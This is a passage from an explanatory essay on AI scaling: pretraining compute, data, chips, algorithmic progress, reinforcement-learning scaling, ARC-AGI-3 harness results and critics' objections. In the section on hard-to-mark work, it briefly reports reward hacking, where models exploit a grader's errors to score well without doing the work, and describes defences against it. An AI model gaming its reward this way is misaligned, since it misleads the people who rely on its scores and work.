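| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
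| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, by 27 points on contest mathematics and by less than four on the multilingual exam. But o3-mini easily beat GPT-4.5 on mathematics and SWE-bench, so OpenAI had found a way to improve on problems with checkable answers that took much less compute. On the freelance jobs, o3-mini did worse than either other model. The models evidently learned different things from the two ways of using compute, and OpenAI expected the two to complement each other.

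The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining compute. OpenAI credits GPT-4.5's gains to new architecture and optimisation methods as well as to compute and data, and the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) mentions new supervision techniques in post-training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called the model proof that the scaling paradigm could continue, because its performance matched what the company would expect from the next order of magnitude of scale (The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*). The loss may well have fallen as expected, but customers could still find the model disappointing at its price. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token as it did for GPT-4o, and ten times as much per output token. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller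 model from Anthropic and saw this as "a big disaster" (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

### Why GPT-5 probably used less

Before GPT-5, each new numbered GPT model used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 across pretraining and post-training combined.

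The explanation is that an extra dollar did the most good in post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made it possible, by a rough estimate, to match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training match the performance from $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. Tripling the post-training budget costs little at that scale, so OpenAI put its effort there. Applying the same methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more experiments and training tasks than OpenAI had time for, since Anthropic was ahead of it at coding.

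These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research computing was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may have used more compute than GPT-4.5 once its experiments are included. The saving in training compute also couldn't last long, because once post-training takes up a large part of the budget, tripling post-training compute nearly triples the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

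GPT-5 weakens the simplest case for scale, that the model trained with more compute is the better model. It is much weaker evidence that pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI found a better use for its next dollar, but pretraining can keep improving models at the forecast rate even when spending the money elsewhere improves them more.

### Enough text

If parameters and tokens grow in proportion, 100 times the compute requires ten times the text. Our larger model above needs 14 trillion tokens, close to what K2-Horizon's flagship used, and another hundredfold increase in compute would require 140 trillion. Training small models on extra text, so that they take less compute to run, raises the requirement further.

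According to *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026), mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse because the text they need grows with all their parameters, including those inactive on a given token. Counting all parameters, K2-Horizon's flagship had about 40 tokens per parameter, rather than 640. Repeating the same text is of limited help. In practitioners' experience, according to the slides, going over it more than about twice harms mixture-of-experts models more than ordinary ones.

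Developers have improved how they filter the web, but most public collections are selections from the same archive, Common Crawl, which limits how much more filtering can help. Developers are therefore interested in synthetic data, meaning text that other models generate. K2-Horizon shows that a capable model can learn from a corpus about two-thirds synthetic. It doesn't show how the same model would have done with 10 trillion more tokens of good human text. That comparison would be hard to run, because developers generate synthetic data for lack of such text.

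Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) addresses the worry that future systems will need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. Its author doubts that a data shortage would stop AI progress from accelerating, but accepts that shortages would slow it.

### Chips and power

OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 graphics chips at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, over 90 to 120 days. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, based on a rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, expects the next model to need 400,000 chips.

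Infobae also calculates that this would take about 1.2 gigawatts of power. That assumes Nvidia's current 72-chip racks, which draw about 140 kilowatts each, plus half as much again for cooling and other equipment. The actual site may use different hardware. At the same rental prices, a run of the same length would cost $2 billion to $4 billion.

If the full fourfold increase in compute went into pretraining, the reducible loss would fall by about 22%, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. Whether that is worth a few billion dollars depends on what the lower loss lets the model do, which the formula doesn't cover. Larger runs are also harder to engineer. OpenAI first coordinated several clusters for GPT-4.5, and *GPT 4.5* quotes a remark from the same discussion that the next tenfold step would require better fault tolerance, the ability to keep a run going when parts of the machine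 fail.

### Better algorithms, or bigger runs again?

Better methods increase effective compute even when the budget stays the same. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from hundreds of published models that the compute needed for a given performance fell roughly threefold a year. That amounts to a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

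In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced that progress. They started with a small modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and removed recent improvements one at a time. Most had raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an older design called an LSTM, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7.

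That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so they trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the transformer's loss falls along a steeper curve. Write the reducible loss as kC^(−a) for the old method and k′C^(−a′) for the new one, with a′ greater than a. If the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match the old one at C, then

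f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/a′).

The gain f(C) therefore keeps growing as long as budgets do, even if nobody invents anything further.

Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical training budget for notable models in 2023, gives an efficiency gain of 352 times from the move to transformers and another 3.7 times from the move from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's allocation. Scale-independent improvements add a factor of 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, eleven years of algorithmic progress might have raised efficiency by only a factor of 20, less than hardware improved in a decade.

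The measured rate of algorithmic progress then depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but they show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer, because their efficiency stays at twice the transformer's.

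I find the mechanism convincing, but I am much less convinced by the size of the effect. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, and the team extrapolated the resulting curves over several orders of magnitude. LSTMs have also had far less tuning than transformers, so better settings may close part of the gap. Ho and Besiroglu's team had also considered changes in the slope and judged their effect on the published record negligible. But newer models in that record also tend to be bigger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate. Anson Ho, who led that analysis, now gives scale-dependence considerable weight in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, although he calls the extrapolation heroic.

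*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's result but suggests a different explanation for it. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because everyone was scaling up, which made those methods the ones worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones. If so, a halt in chip supply would hurt algorithmic progress less than the historical record suggests.

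Other researchers think the word "algorithmic" is misleading. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from better text. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data were worth a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes were worth a factor of 3.7. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests because losses on different text collections can't be compared.

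They warn against concluding that the recipes hardly mattered. Many of the inventions made very large runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting the model into memory, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. Careful filtering probably helps small models most, because they have little capacity for useless text. Both effects would make the recipes matter relatively more at the scale of GPT-4.5.

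Here are the main estimates. Ho's essay collects the first four, including one by Scher and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Estimate | Fall in compute needed, per year | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Statistical model of published results |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3× (2× to 40×) | Statistical model |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× (2× to 50×) | Statistical model, by family of models |
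| Scher (2025) | 20× (2× to 200×) | Compute used by successive models with similar scores |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Small experiments, extrapolated as budgets grew |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Old and new recipes and data at small scale |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's figure and Ho's 2025 figure include part of the gain from post-training, while the two sets of experiments don't. Observational estimates can also include gains from distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's output, without counting the larger model's compute. Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

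The earlier comparison with Cotra's anchors assumed a growth rate of threefold a year, which put the largest runs within a factor of 20 of her short-horizon median. At 1.57-fold a year, they reach only about 10²⁸ operations in 2020 terms, a thousandth of that median. The lower rate is probably too low for large models, and it leaves out reasoning training. Still, any estimate of how close we are to an anchor relies on a growth rate that nobody has measured at the relevant scale.

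Research also takes more compute when a method's gains depend on scale. A method that greatly improves large models may look mediocre in a small trial. The reverse is also common. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, says that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Ho). A shortage of chips could therefore delay both the discovery and the use of better methods.

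### The gains of 2026

After GPT-4.5, OpenAI seems to have left pretraining largely alone for a while. SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model (the model as pretraining leaves it), GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from post-training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which The Next Web reported under the headline *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

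Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from the same spring, was a large enough advance that people looked for a cause. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt suspected larger or better pretraining and guessed, based on Anthropic's total compute, that it used about 10²⁷ FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports his guess and adds that the long-run trend predicts roughly 10²⁷ anyway. It also reports that a search for reliable compute estimates for recent models found none.

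We can roughly estimate the computing capacity available for Astra's training run. Tom's Hardware identifies its chips as Nvidia's Blackwell generation in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them running at full speed for 90 to 120 days would perform 1.9 to 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations. The same calculation for GPT-4.5, using about 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100 and Epoch AI's ranges, gives 0.3 to 1.4 × 10²⁷. Real runs achieve only part of these totals, and lower precision would raise the maximum. Astra's run therefore probably had more capacity than GPT-4.5's, by a factor between a little over one and eight.

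It is unclear how much of that went into pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without dividing the improvement among them. Without that breakdown, we can't use Astra to show either that larger pretraining runs still improve models or that other methods have become the main source of improvement. Outsiders also can't check whether the loss still follows the curve, because that would require the pretraining compute and loss of at least two models trained on comparable text.

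Even with full records, the shares of the gain credited to pretraining and post-training might not add up to 100%. If a better base model makes every later step more productive, part of the gain depends on both. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning began to work on language models partly because pretraining had made them good enough to succeed at some tasks by chance, and if a model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward. Developers could measure this effect by giving two base models of different sizes the same post-training and comparing how much each improves.

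### "AI scaling myths" after two years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued against extrapolation in their essay *AI scaling myths* (2024). They said that people had misunderstood what research on scaling predicts, that developers were already near the limit of high-quality training data, and that the industry was under strong pressure to make models smaller. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

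Their first point is correct. The scaling laws predict loss, and the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla shows how little we can learn from a change in loss alone. The warning about data was partly right. Developers did need more than human writing, but K2-Horizon's team made up the difference with synthetic text.

The pressure towards smaller models looked like the essay's best prediction for about a year and a half. OpenAI publicly questioned whether to keep offering GPT-4.5 because it was so expensive to run, then built GPT-5 with less compute. The retrained GPT-5.5 and the 100,000 chips behind Astra suggest that this pressure delayed larger runs but did not end them.

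The essay's main claim is harder to judge, because nobody has tried scaling alone. Epoch AI finds dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it does from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though GPT-5 broke the pattern of ever larger training runs. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Anyone who took the essay to mean that progress was about to stall was wrong. But the progress came with a new kind of training. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly call it something other than scaling, though the developers using it have since scaled it up as fast as they could.

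## Reinforcement learning, and the abilities critics say scale will not supply

Most of that new training is reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with known answers and code with tests. It gave developers a second large use for training compute. It also taught models to reason at length before answering, so users can now get better answers by using more computation. Critics of scaling say that more computation, whether in training or in answering, will not supply some abilities, including learning on the job and understanding the physical world. Results from 2026 have made some of these objections out of date but have done little to answer others.

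### Practice with a checker

Suppose a model attempts one contest problem 16 times, writing out its reasoning and a final answer each time. A checker awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts slightly more probable and every token in the failures slightly less probable, in proportion to those differences. Over thousands of problems, the model becomes more likely to do whatever tended to precede right answers, such as checking a result or dropping a method that isn't working, without needing human-written solutions to copy.

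If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time. Each attempt also provides little information, because it can run to more than 10,000 tokens but receives a single mark, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), estimates that this kind of training gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as next-token prediction does.

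Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of the cost of reinforcement learning. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts and roughly 3 billion tokens. For the larger of its two models, generating the attempts took 43.8% of the budget, adjusting the parameters 43.5%, and grading 12.7%. The training cost $2.6 million and raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, from 58.4 to 72.6. The smaller model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million.

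Longer reasoning uses more inference compute, which is the compute a model uses to answer a question. Each extra token takes about the same amount, so a chain of reasoning 30 times as long takes about 30 times as much compute. Longer chains help because the model can write down intermediate results, notice mistakes and try another route. According to Ord, reinforcement learning gave the early reasoning models a modest gain at a fixed answer length, and a larger gain by enabling them to make good use of chains about 30 times as long. The larger gain requires the extra compute for every question.

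### A curve that levels off

Reinforcement learning had no equivalent of the pretraining scaling laws until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics. Every 100 steps, they gave it 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training and recorded how often it solved them. Its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

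R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The team's recommended recipe had a ceiling of about 0.61, and in one comparison its B was close to 2. With B at 2, training with twice C_mid delivers 80% of the possible gain, and training with ten times C_mid delivers 99%. A further hundredfold increase in compute could then add at most the remaining 1%. In pretraining, by contrast, each further hundredfold increase still removes about half of the reducible loss.

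To test the formula, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely matched the prediction. But the test covered only a doubling of compute, on the same kind of problems as in training, so it provides little evidence about much larger runs or other tasks.

Developers can also raise the ceiling. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model reason for longer slowed its early progress but lifted the ceiling, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The choice of problems matters too. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a program that keeps generating problems at the edge of what the model can currently solve. On one of its five tasks, the model reached 71.8, against 33.3 for a baseline that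 had stopped improving. Developers can evidently keep improving models through reinforcement learning, but they need bigger models or new problems as well as more compute.

### Ord's price comparison

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute to improve ability, and has looked efficient only because developers began with so little of it. He worked from charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics contest, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale the second gain is half as steep, so climbing from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much compute. The o3 chart shows a roughly similar trend, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold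 increase.

He then extends the comparison to pretraining. By earlier estimates, the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute between numbered GPT models is equivalent to about a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Since each tenfold increase in inference compute is matched by a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, matching the step between GPT models would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

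Developers could afford the early increases because reinforcement learning was still a small share of the total training cost, which also kept GPT-5's training budget down. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company had already reached that point. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5.

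The evidence for these ratios is slight. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and the slopes come from one company's models on versions of one contest. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the running costs may not last so long, because training methods have probably become more efficient since o1 and o3 and the price of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. It accepts that inference is often cheaper than reinforcement learning where either would work, but argues that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute had reached.

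On Khatri's curve, with B at 2, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times the compute, whereas Ord's rule for going from 20% to 80% on a test gives 10,000 times. Khatri and colleagues tracked one model practising one kind of problem and measured its progress towards its own ceiling, while Ord followed raw scores on a separate exam, partly across models. One explanation for the gap is that a model learns its practice problems quickly, and most of the compute is needed to raise the ceiling or transfer the skill to other problems.

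Later events fit part of Ord's forecast. OpenAI went back to pretraining for GPT-5.5, as a company would if the gains it could get from reinforcement learning with little compute were running out. But the models kept improving, so even if Ord's accounting is right, it didn't mean scaling was nearly over.

### Does practice add abilities?

A developer would care less about the price if reinforcement learning reliably produced abilities that pretraining could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that current methods mostly don't. They compared models before and after this training on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

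pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@256 therefore indicates which problems the model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when given one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, an original model of 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this, because when the team read the original model's answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Training had made good answers more frequent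 overall, but had made some rare ones even less likely.

ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Nvidia team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported that it used solution strategies the original model did not. On this view, studies like Yue's had examined training that was too short and too focused on familiar mathematics.

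Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including Liu, then checked the released ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. With thousands of attempts allowed, the second version solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the original had solved. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version succeeded on a single attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the original, yet both solved every puzzle when allowed 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. Liu's original claim holds for those few tasks.

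A model can still learn something while its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem solved once in eight practice attempts already has a pass@256 of nearly 1. Further practice on it can't raise that figure much, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had just failed all eight times, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. The model can learn from failures in their set-up because a wrong answer scores −1, which makes it less likely to try the same solution again.

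The most helpful experiment controls what the model knew before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems of that length. When the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could occasionally solve, pass@128 rose on those and on problems with 15 to 20, by up to 42 percentage points. The models could also apply their skills to a new kind of story if it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not if it was absent.

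This explains much of the disagreement, because public mathematics tests cover material that large models have already seen in pretraining. Such tests keep producing evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that the training changed which answers the models gave but not how they represented arithmetic errors.

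Sharpening existing skills can produce a new ability when a task has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small steps the model can already do until it can chain them into solutions it never produced before. On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time finishes about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. Users would see this as a new ability, even though the model could already do each step more often than not.

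All these experiments used fairly small open models. OpenAI says its 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory (mentioned in passing in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Outsiders can't sample the base model a million times to see whether that model could already produce a proof.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

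François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills it wasn't prepared for. In his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that connects the grids in each pair, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers help little.

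For years, results on the ARC-AGI benchmark supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024, despite much more pretraining. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute. The improvement required compute, but it came only after reinforcement learning had trained models to use it. Chollet was right about pretraining, but he needed harder puzzles to test the models that followed.

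ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. In July, ARC Prize gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores of 97.5% on the original grids and 30.16% on the games. In September, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra.

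They differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and its moves back. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories to fit the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each setting of reasoning effort:

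| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, though the model did better with none than with a little. In the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% used a different harness for each model.

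A better harness doesn't fully explain Astra's lead over Sol. OpenAI had already tripled Sol's score in July by turning on the same two features. The same gain on the official test would have raised Sol to about 23%, still far below Astra. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, claims a much larger effect in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, where it says its harness solved every level with Opus 5. If independent tests confirm this, most of the difficulty was in keeping track of the game rather than understanding it.

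ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the fair comparison between companies and thinks a future AGI should manage without special help. But the adapter score seems more relevant to Chollet's original objection, because a person playing these games doesn't forget every thought between moves, and the adapter supplies memory without hints. The claim that language models can't handle puzzles unlike those in their training no longer holds for games of this kind. ARC Prize adds that the games are small and predictable, with a definite end, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

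### Learning from few examples

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton objected that language models learn by imitating what people write and have no goal in the world that would let them tell whether they did well. An animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts, and Sutton wants machines to learn the same way. Amodei suggests that pretraining partly stands in for evolution. If so, a person's quick learning should be compared with what a model learns from its prompt.

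Part of Sutton's complaint applies better to pretraining than to reinforcement learning, which does give the model a goal and a result. Astra also learned the ARC games from little experience. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median number of actions among people who finished the level, drawn from about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected this measure to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games.

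Amodei's comparison has so far held up. But the efficiency appears only after training, and the training itself is still far less efficient than human learning. The larger MiMo model was trained on 30 trillion tokens before it began making 25,000 attempts per step. Nobody has produced general skill from a child's amount of experience, and more compute doesn't address that objection, since it only lets a model process the extra data that a more efficient learner wouldn't need. The inefficiency matters little for programming, where a model can easily make many attempts, but it matters a lot for surgery or diplomacy.

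### Learning on the job

A new employee is more useful after six months than on the first day, but a language model's parameters stay fixed after release, so whatever it works out for one customer is lost unless some record of it goes back into the prompt. According to The Decoder, a 2025 panel of AI researchers named several gaps, including the inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for past events. Hendrycks's definition of AGI points to similar gaps.

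Developers have responded with longer prompts, notes and compressed histories. Amodei has suggested that such methods, together with broad training, might make true continual learning unnecessary. Results on ARC-AGI-3 support him within a single game. Astra invented its own shorthand for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves, and carried it from one turn to the next. In games that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, so better memory reduced the compute needed.

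Six months of office work is a harder case. The relevant experience would not fit in any prompt, and much of it consists of habits that nobody writes down. A model could store files and search them, but it would still need to pick the right things to search for. A developer could also retrain the model on its own working records, though this risks damaging its other skills and raises privacy problems. New methods of managing memory have largely met the objection for work that lasts hours, but it still holds for work that lasts months.

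### Work that is hard to mark

Amodei's remaining doubt arises because reinforcement learning needs a score, and many valuable tasks don't have one. If models improve only where a program can check the answer, they might become superhuman at mathematics while remaining ordinary at management.

Developers now use other models to grade a model's attempts. In *MiMo-V2.6*, a grading model compares 16 attempts at a task instead of giving the same reward to every attempt that passes the tests. It can rate a clean, short solution above a clumsy one. Xiaomi reports steady gains on ordinary programming and on work that is harder to check, such as web development. The grading took about an eighth of the reinforcement learning budget, so the approach combined compute with a new method.

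The grader used in reinforcement learning can be wrong, and models learn to exploit its errors to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Xiaomi built several layers of defence against it. Zhang and colleagues found that scoring each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer reduced reward hacking, but they could score each step only because they had generated the problems themselves and knew every correct step.

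Judges help most when a competent person could recognise good work on sight, as with a web page, and much less when quality shows only later. Nobody can tell from reading a five-year business plan whether it will succeed, so a model trained on people's opinions of such plans would learn to write persuasive ones. Xiaomi's results weaken the objection only for tasks where quality can be recognised on sight.

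### World models

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks predicting words is the wrong foundation. In his view, a language model trained on text gets only a thin, second-hand account of the world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems built around a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. This model would predict in abstract terms, ignoring details such as the exact movement of leaves, and the system would plan by trying out actions in it.

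ARC Prize found something close to a world model in Astra's play. In one harness that let it run code, Astra faced a maze with guards and moving patrols. It wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols. It also wrote a separate program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. A language model thus carried out the cycle of prediction and planning that LeCun describes, in a game it had never seen. OpenAI has not announced a switch to a design like LeCun's.

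Unlike folding laundry, a maze on a grid has exact rules that fit in a few hundred lines of code. According to The Decoder, the AI researchers' panel also found that models which process images and speech well still lack a deeper understanding of physical reality. Results with games contradict the general claim that language models can't form and use predictive models of an environment. But they hardly bear on LeCun's claim about the physical world, where a model would have to learn from cameras and touch instead of writing down rules.

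### What sceptical experts expected

Ilya Sutskever helped start the era of scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist, and now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. He told Patel in November 2025 that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. He thought the field was returning to a period when ideas mattered more than scale, mainly because models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has less general talent than one who does well after 100 hours.

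The corrected Chinchilla formula is compatible with Sutskever's estimate for pretraining, but it doesn't predict how the lower loss would affect ability. Sutskever also has a company whose strategy depends on research mattering more than size, just as Amodei's depends on scale. Astra's ARC results ten months later are some evidence against the broad version of Sutskever's view, because the model coped well with games it had not practised, though OpenAI had changed its methods as well as the scale.

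In the best-known survey on the question, from the 2025 Presidential Panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, as van der Weij summarises the result. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, and 53% came from North America. The sample therefore reflects academic opinion more than the views of people who train the largest models. Company researchers know more about recent results, but they also have more to gain from optimism.

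The question's wording matters more than the sample. It covered all current approaches, not just language models, and didn't ask whether AGI was near. It also left respondents to decide what counts as current. In early 2025, long reinforcement learning runs on software tasks were new, as were harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning from one move to the next. A respondent who expected progress to require changes like these, and counted them as new approaches, could have answered "unlikely" and been right. Another who expected the same progress but counted them as current approaches would have answered differently.

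## Why test scores jump between models, and how well the jumps are predicted

In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on games, and by September Astra had reached 62.7%. A score close to zero may mean that an ability is far off, or that the next model will have it. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about why scores jump like this between models, and several teams have tried to forecast the jumps using results from smaller models.

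### Tasks that only large models could do

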